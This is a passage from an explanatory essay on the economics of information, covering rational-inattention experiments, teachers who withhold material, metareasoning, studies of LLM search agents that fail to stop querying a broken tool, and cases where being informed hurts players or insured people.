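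In Caplin and Dean's experiments, people learned more when the rewards were higher and concentrated on the differences that mattered most for their pay. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) then tested both the general theory and the mutual-information cost. Students saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and chose an action whose payoff depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone could be right every time by counting, but hardly anyone did. Those who didn't count saved mainly effort, because everyone had to stay until the slowest person finished.

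In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, there were either 49 or 51 red balls. Participants could take a safe option or a second option that was slightly better with 51 red balls and worse with 49. When there were 51, they chose the second option 28% of the time. The researchers then added a third option, which paid a lot with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. With this option available, the share choosing the second option when there were 51 red balls rose to 56%. The new option made it worth finding out how many balls were red, and people who found 51 then knew that the second option was best. Adding an option could not have made an existing one more popular if people merely had changeable tastes or a fixed ability to see the difference. Only 28 people took part, but the effect is large and statistically significant.

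Another experiment varied the reward for correctly saying whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A correct answer gave each of the 52 participants a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. Their accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Of the participants, 81% showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions. As Dean and Neligh acknowledge, this test is fairly easy to pass, because in this design it mostly requires that people do not become less accurate when the reward goes up.

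The rewards were also smaller than they look. Each person answered 200 questions and was paid for only one, chosen at random, so a correct answer was worth an average of 19 cents at the top reward. Replacing a guess with certainty was worth about 9.5 cents at the top reward and half a cent at the lowest, so it isn't surprising that most people took a quick look instead of counting up to 100 balls.

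### Where the mutual-information cost fits badly

These experiments support the general theory but not the mutual-information cost. That cost has only one unknown, λ, so a person's accuracy at one reward can be used to predict their accuracy at every other. The table applies the logit rule to the average accuracy in the reward experiment, with λ calculated first from the lowest reward and then from the highest.

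| Chance of $40 for a correct answer | Observed accuracy | Predicted from the lowest reward | Predicted from the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 67% | 51% |
| 40% | 71% | 99.6% | 62% |
| 70% | 72% | 99.99% | 69% |
| 95% | 75% | almost 100% | 75% |

The theory predicts that people who are 67% accurate for a 5% chance of the prize will be nearly perfect for a 40% chance, but they fall far short. Group averages exaggerate the shortfall, because a group that mixes people who always count with people who always guess will respond less to rewards than a single person with an intermediate attention cost. But Dean and Neligh found the same pattern in individuals. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than predicted in 66 of 221 comparisons between two reward levels, and significantly faster in 8. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* also reports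 that people respond to incentives less than the theory predicts.

The prediction that people stop looking when they are already sure enough has somewhat better support. Dean and Neligh used each person's accuracy when two states were equally likely to work out when that person should stop looking. They then told participants that one state had a probability of 0.75. Among those who clearly should have stopped looking, 46% never chose the less likely answer, compared with 10% of those who clearly should have continued. The difference is in the predicted direction, but over half of the people who should have stopped still sometimes chose the less likely answer. The two groups were also small, with 15 and 10 people.

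The mutual-information cost predicts choices least accurately when some states look more alike than others. Dean and Neligh paid 23 people to say whether the number of red balls was above 50, with up to 20 possible numbers. Since the pay depended only on which side of the cutoff the number fell, the theory predicts as many mistakes with 51 red balls as with 60. But people made more mistakes near the cutoff, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each ball farther from it.

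This failure follows from the assumption that people can ask any question they like. Someone who could ask an assistant "are there more than 50?" would find 51 balls as easy to judge as 60, but someone who has to look at the balls finds 51 harder. Dean and Neligh got a much better fit by adding a cost for telling neighbouring numbers apart and letting the cost of greater accuracy rise more steeply. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that mutual information suits some situations better than others, and expect it to work best for repeated decisions in which people have learned where to look.

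Another problem with charging for changes in belief is that the cost of a test then depends on what the agent believed beforehand. In the two-state case, becoming certain costs 0.35 when the states are equally likely but only 0.16 when one of them has a probability of 0.9, although counting the balls takes the same effort in both cases. Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, prove that costs based on a person's resulting beliefs are often inconsistent with costs based on the test the person carries out. This matters when an agent pays for a particular search or measurement, because the price is the same even if the agent already has a good idea of the answer.

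Sims's original version, with a fixed limit on attention, also conflicts with some evidence. If people always use their full capacity, higher pay can change what they attend to but not how much they take in. In a task with a single question, accuracy should be the same at every reward. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, using data from earlier experiments, and rejected it for judging the colours of balls, comparing shapes and counting dots. In the dot task, people had to pick the right number between 38 and 42. If they had learned at the lowest rewards what they learned at the highest, their results there would have improved by 24% of the maximum payoff.

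They could not reject a fixed limit when people judged the size of an angle, probably because people can count dots more carefully but gain little from looking at an angle for longer. The result was also inconclusive for a task with equations, where people were already right more than 80% of the time for very little pay. Caplin and colleagues mention a related finding for a machine-learning system that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. What the system learns depends on the penalties for errors during training, in a way that a fixed capacity cannot explain.

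Together, these experiments support the idea that people pay more attention when attention is worth more, provided that effort improves what they can see. They give much less reason to trust the exact figures from the two-state case, such as 88%, to predict what a real person would do.

### A teacher who withholds part of the answer

So far the agent has chosen from all the available information, but someone else often decides what is available. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study an adviser who wants the agent to make good decisions but doesn't count the effort this takes. They find that the adviser can improve the agent's decisions by withholding some information.

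*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) illustrates this with a teacher who prepares a student for an exam. The correct answer to each exam statement is 1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if it is uncertain. The student answers with any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks equal to the squared distance from the correct answer. The teacher cares only about marks, while the student also cares about effort. His effort is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities he assigns to the three answers, multiplied by a constant. Like mutual information, this measure increases as he learns more, but it is simpler.

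Suppose the three answers are equally likely and the unit cost is 1. If the student studies nothing, he answers 0 every time and loses 0.67 marks per question on average.

If the teacher gives him everything, he could learn every answer and lose no marks, but this would take 0.67 in effort and leave him no better off than learning nothing. He does best by learning only enough to sort the statements into two groups, with the true ones in one, the false ones in the other, and the uncertain ones assigned at random. He answers 2/3 for one group and −2/3 for the other, which loses 0.22 marks and takes 0.22 in effort.

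Now suppose the teacher tells him only which statements are true and leaves the false and uncertain ones mixed together. He answers 1 for the true statements and −1/2 for the rest. He loses only 0.17 marks this way, but it takes 0.33 in effort.

| What the student can study | Marks lost | Effort | Total loss to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Only which statements are true | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
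| Everything | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The student works harder with less material because the teacher has removed his preferred way of saving effort. When everything is available, he can save effort by not fully distinguishing the uncertain statements from the true and false ones. The restricted material lets him learn only whether a statement is true, and learning that less thoroughly would lose him more in marks than it would save in effort.

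Withholding information can help only if there is more than one thing to learn. With two states, the agent can learn only which one is true, so an adviser who withholds information can only limit how sure the agent becomes. Hiding information could not raise the agent's accuracy above 88% in the two-state case. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that full information always leads to the best decisions when there is a single issue, but sometimes doesn't when there are several.

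The teacher's best strategy in the exam example also depends on the student's unit cost of attention. If it is 0.5 or less, the student will willingly learn everything, so the teacher should withhold nothing. At somewhat higher costs, the teacher does best to present some of the true and false statements as uncertain. At still higher costs, it is better to push the uncertain statements towards one side, much as the teacher does in the example by leaving them with the false ones. These are mathematical results about agents who allocate their attention perfectly. To use them, a real teacher would have to know a student's costs quite precisely, and a student who realised what the teacher was doing might object.

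The student himself is never worse off with more material, counting both marks and effort, because he can still learn what he would have learned from the restricted version with the same effort. This is the reasoning of Good's theorem, applied to the payoff after subtracting effort.

This protection depends on the assumption that the student needs effort only for what he takes in, so skipping the rest takes none. If he has to read through a thousand pages to find the ten he wants, the other 990 also take effort, and he may be better off without them. The argument also doesn't cover an agent that can't ignore the information it is given, which is one reason it doesn't apply to language models that become less accurate when given more text.

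The student loses 0.17 marks with the restricted material and 0.22 with all the material, because he uses the extra information to learn something easier instead of adding it to what he would otherwise have learned. He gives up 0.06 marks and saves 0.11 in effort. An observer who saw only the exam results might wrongly conclude that the extra information was harmful. If the student had learned all of it on top of the restricted material, he would have lost no marks, so its gross value is 0.17. He is rationally ignorant because he declines to learn it all to save effort.

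The observer would also be wrong to recommend the restricted material for the student's own sake, since it raises his total loss from 0.44 to 0.50. Her advice makes more sense when one person makes the effort and someone else suffers from the mistakes. Lipnowski and colleagues cite earlier work on courts, in which a judge decides what evidence the jurors may consider and the jurors decide how much of it to examine. It includes examples in which excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors. The jurors might prefer to have all the evidence and skim it, but the defendant has good reason to prefer the judge's selection.

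## AI search agents that must decide when to stop

Each search an AI system runs usually costs the same, however much or little the system learns from it. Each further step of calculation also takes time and electricity, so the system needs a rule for when to stop and act.

### The value of one more computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, whose work on the subject includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), based such a rule on what they called the value of computation. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, restate the definition:

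VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − expected cost of computing

Here b is what the agent currently believes, and c is a computation, which may be a search or a step of thought. Both terms on the right assume that the agent carries out c and then continues for as long as that is worthwhile. Stopping has a value of zero, so the agent should stop when no computation has a positive value and take whichever action looks best. The value of computation is a net value, unlike the expected improvement, which is gross.

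Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat the choice between computing and acting as a decision problem of its own. At each point the agent has a list of results so far. It can buy another result at price c, which now stands for a price, or stop and take the best option. A plan for doing this is worth

E[max μᵢ − cN]

where N is the number of computations before the agent stops, and μᵢ is the expected payoff of option i given everything it has found by then.

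Suppose an agent must choose between two methods of doing a task, a case adapted from Hay and colleagues. Method A works half the time. Method B works either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal odds. The agent can simulate B before choosing, but each run subtracts 0.005 from its payoff. Choosing without a simulation has an expected payoff of 0.5. One successful simulation raises B's chance of working to 0.556, so the agent uses B, while one failure lowers it to 0.444, so the agent uses A. A single simulation therefore raises the expected payoff to 0.528, or 0.523 after the deduction.

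If the first simulation succeeds, a second one is worth nothing by itself, because even a failure would only bring B level with A and give the agent no reason to switch. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore stops. But two failures in a row would make A the better choice, and two more successes would make B look better still. If the agent continues until successes and failures differ by two, it runs 3.6 simulations on average and its expected payoff is 0.55 − 0.018 = 0.532.

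Hay and colleagues call the one-step rule myopic. They prove that whenever it continues, the best plan does too, so it may stop too soon but never too late. They also prove that the best plan averages no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the payoff. In the launch example, perfect information was worth 40, so a firm that could repeat an imperfect test costing 15 should average no more than 2.7 tests.

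As in Good's theorem, the agent can always keep its original choice, so it stops only because further search uses resources. In 1968, Good proposed that chess programs could control their search this way.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. To find the best plan, the agent has to consider the sequences of results it might see and what it would do after each. If it also has to check whether that effort is worthwhile, it needs another calculation, which takes more computation, and so on without end.

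Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, explains that when the reasoner is good, perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none in many settings, because it reaches the same decision using more computation. Some metareasoning can still be better than either extreme. In the example with methods A and B, the best plan beats the myopic rule by 0.009. If finding that plan takes as much computing as two simulations, which carry a penalty of 0.01, the agent should use the myopic rule.

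Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, respond to the regress by changing what the designer should optimise. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. A bounded-optimal program may follow a crude rule instead of finding the best amount of thought for each decision.

The designer still has to decide when to stop looking for a better program. But she can search in advance and spread the effort over every decision the program will make. However, a program suited to one environment may do badly in another.

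Callaway and colleagues show how a program can learn such a rule through practice. The value of the information from further computing must lie between the value of one more result and the value of perfect information. Their method learns how much weight to give these two values and the penalty for computing. They tested it on an agent that incurs a penalty for each sample it takes before predicting which of two outcomes will occur. The learned rule came within about 5% of the best possible performance at every penalty level. At levels where more than one sample was worthwhile, it beat the myopic rule by an average of 20%.

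### A search tool that has stopped working

Whenever a search tool returns something unhelpful, an agent built on a language model must decide whether to keep searching. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether such agents stop when their own judgment of the results suggests they should.

The agents answered questions that required finding two facts, such as who a person is and then something about that person's band. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. The agent could search for a page, look up a keyword or submit an answer, and had eight actions in all. If it used all eight without answering, the researchers counted the question as wrong.

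The researchers made the source fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. The source always worked in one condition and never worked in another. In three more, it recovered after one, two or three failures, and in the last it failed from the third result onwards. Giving up at the first useless result therefore loses the questions on which the source would have recovered, but an agent that never gives up uses its whole budget when the source has stopped working for good.

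Zhang and colleagues measured the agents' judgments separately from their actions. After each result, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy whether the result was useful, so the question could not affect what the agent did next. They tested seven agents: four open models from the Qwen and Llama families, a search model called Search-R1, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Wherever they recorded judgments, the agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most also recognised a paragraph containing one of the needed facts as useful, so they weren't calling everything useless.

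The agents seldom acted on these judgments. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they nearly always searched until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 such questions. When the researchers made it answer all of them at that point, it got 114 (40%) right from its training alone.

The agents may have kept searching because they expected further searches to help. The researchers asked three small models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B was too optimistic about continuing, and Qwen2.5-7B about answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering. Mistaken expectations may explain some of the searching, but not the cases where a model continued despite rating answering more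 highly.

### Whether to make a sixth search

In one version of the experiment, a correct answer earned 1 point and each search or lookup deducted 0.05 points. A further call is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points, counting what the agent could do with later calls.

For the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Zhang and colleagues compared making the model answer immediately after five useless results with letting it continue on its own. Continuing took 2.5 to 2.6 more calls on average. The last column below subtracts 0.125, the penalty for 2.5 calls, from the chance of success.

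| Model | Success if it answers now | Success if it continues | Net payoff from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.1% | 6.5% | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 0.5% | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 1.3% | −0.11 |

Answering at once incurs no further deduction, so its net payoff is between 0.15 and 0.17, or 0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Using the remaining three actions to search would reduce the payoff by 0.15 and leave the question unanswered.

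Continuing to search lowers the agent's chance of success, even before counting the price of the calls, because the agent runs out of actions. The extra results themselves do no harm. After reading a sixth useless paragraph, the agent could still give the answer it would have given after the fifth, unless the search used its eighth and last action. Because actions are scarce, using one is part of the cost of the information. An agent that answers after five useless results is therefore rationally ignorant of what a sixth search would return.

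If the useless text itself did the damage, agents that read twice as much of it should do worse. Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16 actions for models that were told their budget. With a source that always failed, Qwen2.5-7B then made 13.4 calls instead of 6.8 and got 9% of questions right with either budget. Qwen3-8B made 12.0 calls instead of 5.8 and got 18% right instead of 20%, a difference well within chance variation on 300 questions.

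The results for Llama-3.1-8B are less clear. It got 6% right when told it had a budget of eight actions, which usually led it to answer on the last one, and 14% when the researchers made it answer after five useless results. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra text, because the instructions also differed and the model submitted fewer answers when told its budget. Doubling the budget lowered its accuracy only from 6% to 5%, which suggests that any harm from the text was small.

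In this experiment, five useless results are more than enough reason to stop, but three are too few. Suppose that an agent knows the six conditions, considers them equally likely and can count on a working source to return something useful. After one useless result, the chance that the next search will work is 1/4. It rises to 1/3 after two and 1/2 after three, when the source will either recover on the next search or never recover, and it falls to zero after four.

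Take Qwen3-8B, which was right half the time when the source recovered after three failures and about 15% of the time from memory. After three useless results, it can make one more search and answer from memory if that fails too. If the source has recovered, it needs at most three more calls. The plan is worth at least

0.5 × (0.50 − 0.15) + 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.20

compared with 0.15 for answering immediately. It should search a fourth time and then, if the result is useless, stop. A myopic agent might not make the fourth search, because one good result seldom answers a question that needs two facts.

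### Stating the budget, the price or the rule

The basic instructions left out the eight-action limit and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong. An agent given neither fact might reasonably keep searching, so Zhang and colleagues tried giving the agents more information.

Stating the limit and showing a countdown made the small models answer, but mostly on the last action allowed. When the source was failing and the limit was eight, between 51% and 79% of their answers came on the eighth action. When the limit was 16, their typical answer moved to the sixteenth. They were responding to the deadline, so they used nearly every call allowed.

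Stating the price of 0.05 per call made little further difference to the small models, which still waited for the deadline, but Claude Haiku 4.5 responded much more. Its success across the six conditions rose from 52% to 66%, although part of the gain may come from the researchers' better handling of badly formatted outputs. When a source was failing, it answered almost every question, typically on its seventh action, but a longer run of useless results did not make it more likely to answer. Its net payoff still improved greatly, because it made fewer calls and answered more questions correctly.

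The researchers also instructed the models to stop searching and answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 only partly followed this rule. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B often answered early, regardless of what they had found. Showing the small models a running count of useless results did not make them stop at five either.

Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before each action led to the opposite mistake of stopping too early. When the source kept failing, the model answered from memory on 97% of questions, compared with 11% without the extra reasoning. But when the source recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

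Some agents may have stayed with the broken tool because they had no other way to search. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan point out in *Before Agents Decide* (2026) that a value-of-information rule can rank only the actions an agent has. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a slower backup search that always worked. Qwen3-32B usually switched to it after the first useless result. By its fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the backup on only 17% of questions. Its accuracy was 5%, compared with 50% when the main search worked.

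### Making the agent answer

The most reliable remedy was to force the agent to stop searching. The harness, the program that runs the model and passes its requests to the tools, counted the results that the agent judged useless. After five in a row, it removed every action except answering.

The rule raised average success across the six conditions by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. On a source that always failed, Haiku's share of correct answers rose from 0% to 38%. Doubling the budget did not change when the rule took effect. The rule also did slightly better than one that labelled results useless at random but equally often, so the timing of the judgments mattered. The model's own judgment may not be necessary, because a simple program that labelled a result useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well.

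Asking the model for a judgment after every result takes three to five extra calls per question. The regress that Sezener describes then becomes a practical problem, because deciding whether to search can take more compute than the searches it avoids. Zhang and colleagues subtracted 0.05 for every extra call when they calculated the net payoff. They also tested a version that avoids these calls by having the harness scan the agent's reasoning for words that dismiss a result.

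| Net payoff per question | Left alone | Budget stated | Rule, asking for judgments | Rule, reading the agent's reasoning | Budget stated and reasoning read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.010 | 0.083 | −0.053 | 0.033 | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.043 | 0.043 | −0.192 | 0.044 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.208 | 0.272 | 0.069 | 0.265 | 0.294 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.271 | 0.399 | 0.165 | 0.355 | 0.399 |

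When each judgment counts as much as a search, the rule leaves every model worse off than no rule at all. A one-word judgment would normally use far fewer resources than a search, so these figures understate how well the rule would normally do. Reading the agent's reasoning removes most of the problem, and three of the four models do best when this is combined with a stated budget. Russell and Subramanian recommend a similar approach, in which a designer finds a rule that takes little computation and works well in a given environment, so the agent doesn't have to calculate anything.

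How well the rule works also depends on the agent's environment. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of five by trying values on separate questions, with sources that recovered after at most three failures. When they tested sources that recovered after five failures, the rule made the agent answer just before the search started working again. Qwen3-8B's success fell from 41% to 20%, and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%.

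Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception to the main finding. Without help, it answered 69 of 100 questions on a source that always failed, and it was somewhat more likely to stop when the evidence against the source was stronger. But it used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have made it answer. The rule raised its success on the failing source from 40% to 51%, though the gain across all six conditions was not statistically significant. Search-R1 answered after five useless results on 18% of questions, more often than the other open models, but it also called most real results useless, so its judgments are not very informative.

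Most of the conditions used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers used newer systems such as Claude Fable 5.1 only to label data. Sonnet 5's results give some reason to expect that stronger models will stop more sensibly, but those results come from only 100 questions.

Paragraphs from unrelated questions are also easier to recognise as useless than the stale or incomplete pages a real search tool might return. When Zhang and colleagues used paragraphs on the right topic that lacked the answer, the open models were less reliable at recognising them as useless and still seldom stopped. The benefit of stopping also depends on what the model learned in training, which may well include the Wikipedia facts these questions concern. An agent searching for today's share price would gain much less by answering from memory.

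### Choosing tools in advance and training agents to stop

Some methods limit the search before it begins. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, start with a list of tools ranked by their likely relevance to a task, and choose how far down the list to go before the agent uses any of them. A set of tools earns 1 if it includes everything the task needs, minus its total cost multiplied by λ, the price of one unit of cost. If the choice is only between stopping and adding one more tool, the rule is to add it when

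increase in expected value / cost of the tool ≥ λ

Ranking tools by relevance alone can therefore lead to the wrong choice. Take a simpler case in which each tool adds value independently and λ is 0.1. A tool that adds 0.3 and costs 4 is not worth including, because 0.3/4 is 0.075, which is below λ. A tool that adds 0.2 and costs 1 ranks lower but is worth including, because its ratio is 0.2.

The one-step rule has the same weakness as the myopic rule of Hay and colleagues. If a task needs two more tools and neither is useful alone, adding the first appears to gain nothing. Feng and colleagues therefore train their system to compare stopping now with the best later stopping point. In a test on retail customer-service tasks, the system reduced the number of information-gathering tools available to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with about the same task success. It makes its choice before any tool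 runs, so it can't adjust if a tool is broken.

In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) try to train a language model to recognize when to stop searching. During training, a controller scores each search by how new and helpful its results are. After several low scores in a row, it signals the model to stop. If the model tries to stop while searches are still productive, the controller may signal it to continue. The controller intervenes less as training goes on, and the finished model works without it.

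Across seven sets of questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 9.4 percentage points higher than that of the comparable version of Search-R1, whose training rewarded correct answers without guiding individual searches. Only part of the gain comes from better stopping, because the method also teaches the model how much of each document to read. In a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the signals to stop or continue lowered average accuracy from 41% to 38%.

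Xiong and colleagues don't set a price per search, so their method can't adjust to a search that costs ten times as much. They tested it only with a working search engine, so it's unclear whether the trained model would stop using one that had failed.

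## Players harmed because others know they are informed

Good's theorem assumes that learning something doesn't change how other people act. This holds when an AI agent makes one search too many, which wastes a call but doesn't affect anyone else's behavior. The assumption often fails in a game, which in economics means any situation where each person's result depends on what the others choose. If the others know that a player is informed, they may treat her differently, and she may end up worse off even though the information was free.

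### Osborne's two-state game

Wheeler reproduces a small example from a game theory textbook by the economist Martin Osborne. There are two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses T or B and, at the same time, Player 2 chooses L, M or R. Some of Player 2's payoffs are multiples of ε, a number between 0 and 1/2 that is set to 0.1 here. Each cell gives Player 1's payoff followed by Player 2's.

| | L | M | R |
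|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Player 1 chooses T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, Player 1 chooses B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Player 1 chooses T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Player 1 chooses B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If nobody knows the state, M and R are both gambles for Player 2. Each is worth 1.5 on average if Player 1 chooses B and 0.15 if he chooses T. L is worth more in both cases, 2 if he chooses B and 0.2 if he chooses T, so she chooses L whatever she expects him to do. Player 1 can work this out, and since L gives him 2 if he chooses B and 1 if he chooses T, he chooses B. Both players get 2.

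Now suppose someone tells Player 2 the state for free, and Player 1 knows this. Whatever Player 1 does, her best choice is R in the first state and M in the second, so she will never choose L. Player 1 would then get 0 from B, so he chooses T, which gives him 1 and her 0.3. The gross value of the information to her is 0.3 − 2 = −1.7. Player 1's payoff also falls by 1, although he learned nothing.

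Player 2 can't recover her loss by ignoring what she knows, because she gets only 0.2 if she goes back to L while Player 1 plays T. L was worth 2 to her only because Player 1 played B, and he will do that only if he expects L. She could tell him that she will play L, but he has good reason to doubt it, because if he plays B she can get 3 by switching to M or R. According to the teaching site Game Theory 101, private information can remove the credibility that ignorance can give a cooperative strategy.

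Telling Player 2 the state changed both what she knows and what Player 1 thinks she knows, and it helps to separate the two. In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, Liu considers a case in which Player 2 knows the state but Player 1 wrongly believes she doesn't. He still chooses B, and she gets 3. The table adds the opposite case, in which he wrongly believes she knows the state.

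| Player 2's payoff | Player 1 thinks she doesn't know the state | Player 1 thinks she knows it |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know it | 2 | 0.2 |
| She knows it | 3 | 0.3 |

Player 2 does better if she knows the state, by 1 or 0.1 depending on what Player 1 believes. All the harm comes from his belief that she knows, which lowers her payoff even if it is false, by 1.8 or 2.7 depending on whether she knows. If she turns down the information but can't prove it, she gets 0.2, the lowest payoff in the table.

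Refusing to look therefore helps her only if Player 1 can see that she refused. If he knows she could have looked in private, he should assume she did, since looking would benefit her whatever he believed.

### A car dealer who knows too much

Wheeler compares the game to the market for used cars, which George Akerlof analysed in 1970. Suppose half of the cars are good. A good car is worth $10,000 to the dealer and $12,000 to a customer, and a bad one is worth $2,000 and $4,000. If neither can tell good cars from bad, a car is worth $6,000 on average to the dealer and $8,000 to the customer. They can trade at $7,000, and each gains $1,000 on average.

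If the dealer can tell the cars apart, and the customer knows it, good cars no longer sell. The dealer won't sell one for less than $10,000, but a customer who offered that much would get offers of bad cars too, and the average car is worth only $8,000 to her. Only the bad cars sell, say at $3,000. The dealer gains $1,000 on each bad car, which make up half his stock, and nothing on the rest. His average gain is $500 per car, half what it would be if he couldn't tell the cars apart.

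Dealers have largely dealt with this problem by certifying their cars and backing the certificates with warranties, so customers learn what the dealers know. Wheeler points out that it would also help if dealers knew as little as their customers.

### News that comes before the insurance

Information can also do harm when everybody receives it. Suppose two farmers each have 100, and a flood will hit one of their farms and destroy 64. Each farm is equally likely to be hit. Both farmers are risk averse and value wealth at its square root. Without a deal, a farmer ends up with either 100 or 36, for an expected utility of (10 + 6)/2 = 8, which is as good as having 64 for certain. But they can agree beforehand that whoever escapes the flood will pay the other 32. Each then has 68 for certain.

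Now suppose a forecaster announces which farm the flood will hit before the farmers have signed anything. The farmer who will escape has no reason to pay 32, so there is no deal. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore faces the gamble between 100 and 36 again, which is worth 4 less to her than the deal. Each would pay the forecaster up to 4 to keep quiet. A farmer can't solve the problem by ignoring the forecast, because she needs the other farmer to ignore it too.

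Hirshleifer (1971) concluded in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that a whole market of risk-averse people who have not yet traded would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal which state of the world is coming. An announcement would change the prices of what they own, and they don't know in advance whether they would gain or lose. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

The announcement would have done the farmers no harm if they had signed their deal first. Hirshleifer thought it more reasonable to assume that people have already traded when news arrives, in which case they have no reason to pay for silence. He also noted that news can be useful enough to make up for the lost insurance. If the forecast gives the threatened farmer time to move her animals, and this saves a little more than 6 of the 64, both farmers are better off expecting a forecast than expecting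 a deal.

Information can be valuable to one person even when it has no value to the group. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone will have 200 units of corn next year in a good state and 80 in a bad one. Telling everyone the state changes the price of corn but not what anyone eats, because they all own the same thing and have nothing to trade. But if only one person learned the state, he could sell his claims to corn in the state that won't happen and buy more in the one that will. Under Hirshleifer's assumptions, he would value this about as much as nearly doubling his corn next year. His gain comes at the expense of the people he trades with, so people may spend real resources to learn the state first, even though knowing it doesn't help them as a group.

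People who disagree may even pay to make information public. Hirshleifer describes a horse race that costs $100 to stage. Knowing which horse is faster is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of his horse and expects to win $90 in bets would not stage the race alone, but several such owners would share the cost. So people may not act as if they want less information, even where the Hirshleifer effect exists.

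### Genetic tests that insurers can see

Health insurance is a good setting for studying this effect because people can learn from a genetic test whether they are at high risk before they buy cover. Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla (2019) compare two rules in *How Is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected by Genetic Testing?* Under a disclosure duty, anyone who takes a test must show the result to insurers. Untested people pay an average premium, while tested people pay less after a good result and more after a bad one. Under a consent law, people can show a good result and withhold a bad one.

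The researchers studied this choice in a laboratory experiment that did not mention health. Participants chose between a sure payoff, which stood for not taking the test, and a lottery, which stood for taking it. The payoffs came from a model of competing insurers, with four costs of testing. For the consent law, the researchers also varied how many high-risk people were hiding their results in the group that paid the average premium.

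Participants chose the test much less often when they had to disclose the result, and most of them then declined it even when its cost was low. The test was useful in the model, since people who learned that they were at low risk could stop paying for prevention they didn't need. Cost alone therefore can't explain the drop in testing, which came from people avoiding the gamble over premiums.

This is good evidence that people dislike such a gamble, but not that they would recognise one when a doctor offers them a test. The researchers built the insurers' response into the payoffs, so participants didn't need to foresee it. Bardey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Miller and Tucker of American states' genetic privacy laws, which found that testing for cancer risk spread more where people controlled who else could receive their results. This gives the experiment some support from outside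 the laboratory, though states that pass such laws may differ in other ways too.

The consent law protects people who take the test at the expense of those who don't. When high-risk people can claim to be untested, insurers have to raise the group's average premium. In the experiment, more participants took the test as this problem grew, because a good result let them escape the higher premium.

Evidence from financial markets is more mixed. *Information Distribution and Attitudes Toward Risk in an Experimental Market* compares theory with the preferences of participants in a laboratory market for risky assets. In theory, they should like a market with no informed traders best, one where everyone is informed second, and one where half are informed least. Participants did prefer no informed traders to all informed traders, as Hirshleifer's argument would suggest, but they liked the half-informed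 market best. They may have hoped to be in the informed half, much as each of Hirshleifer's owners expects to have the faster horse.

### A free sample that lowers the buyer's payoff

Someone who sells harmful information may be able to profit from the damage. Milchtaich (2026), in *Freemium Model for Information Provision*, studies a seller who first gives some information away and then charges for more. The seller cares only about revenue, not about what the buyer does with the information.

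In one of Milchtaich's examples, a judge convicts whenever the chance of guilt is at least 50%, and a prosecutor only wants convictions. Take 100 cases in which the chance of guilt is 80%. The judge would convict in all of them, so the prosecutor has no reason to buy an investigation. The seller then investigates for free and shows the judge the results. The investigation points to innocence for all 20 innocent defendants and, by design, for 16 of the 80 guilty ones. The chance of guilt among these 36 defendants is 16/36, or 44%, so the judge will acquit them.

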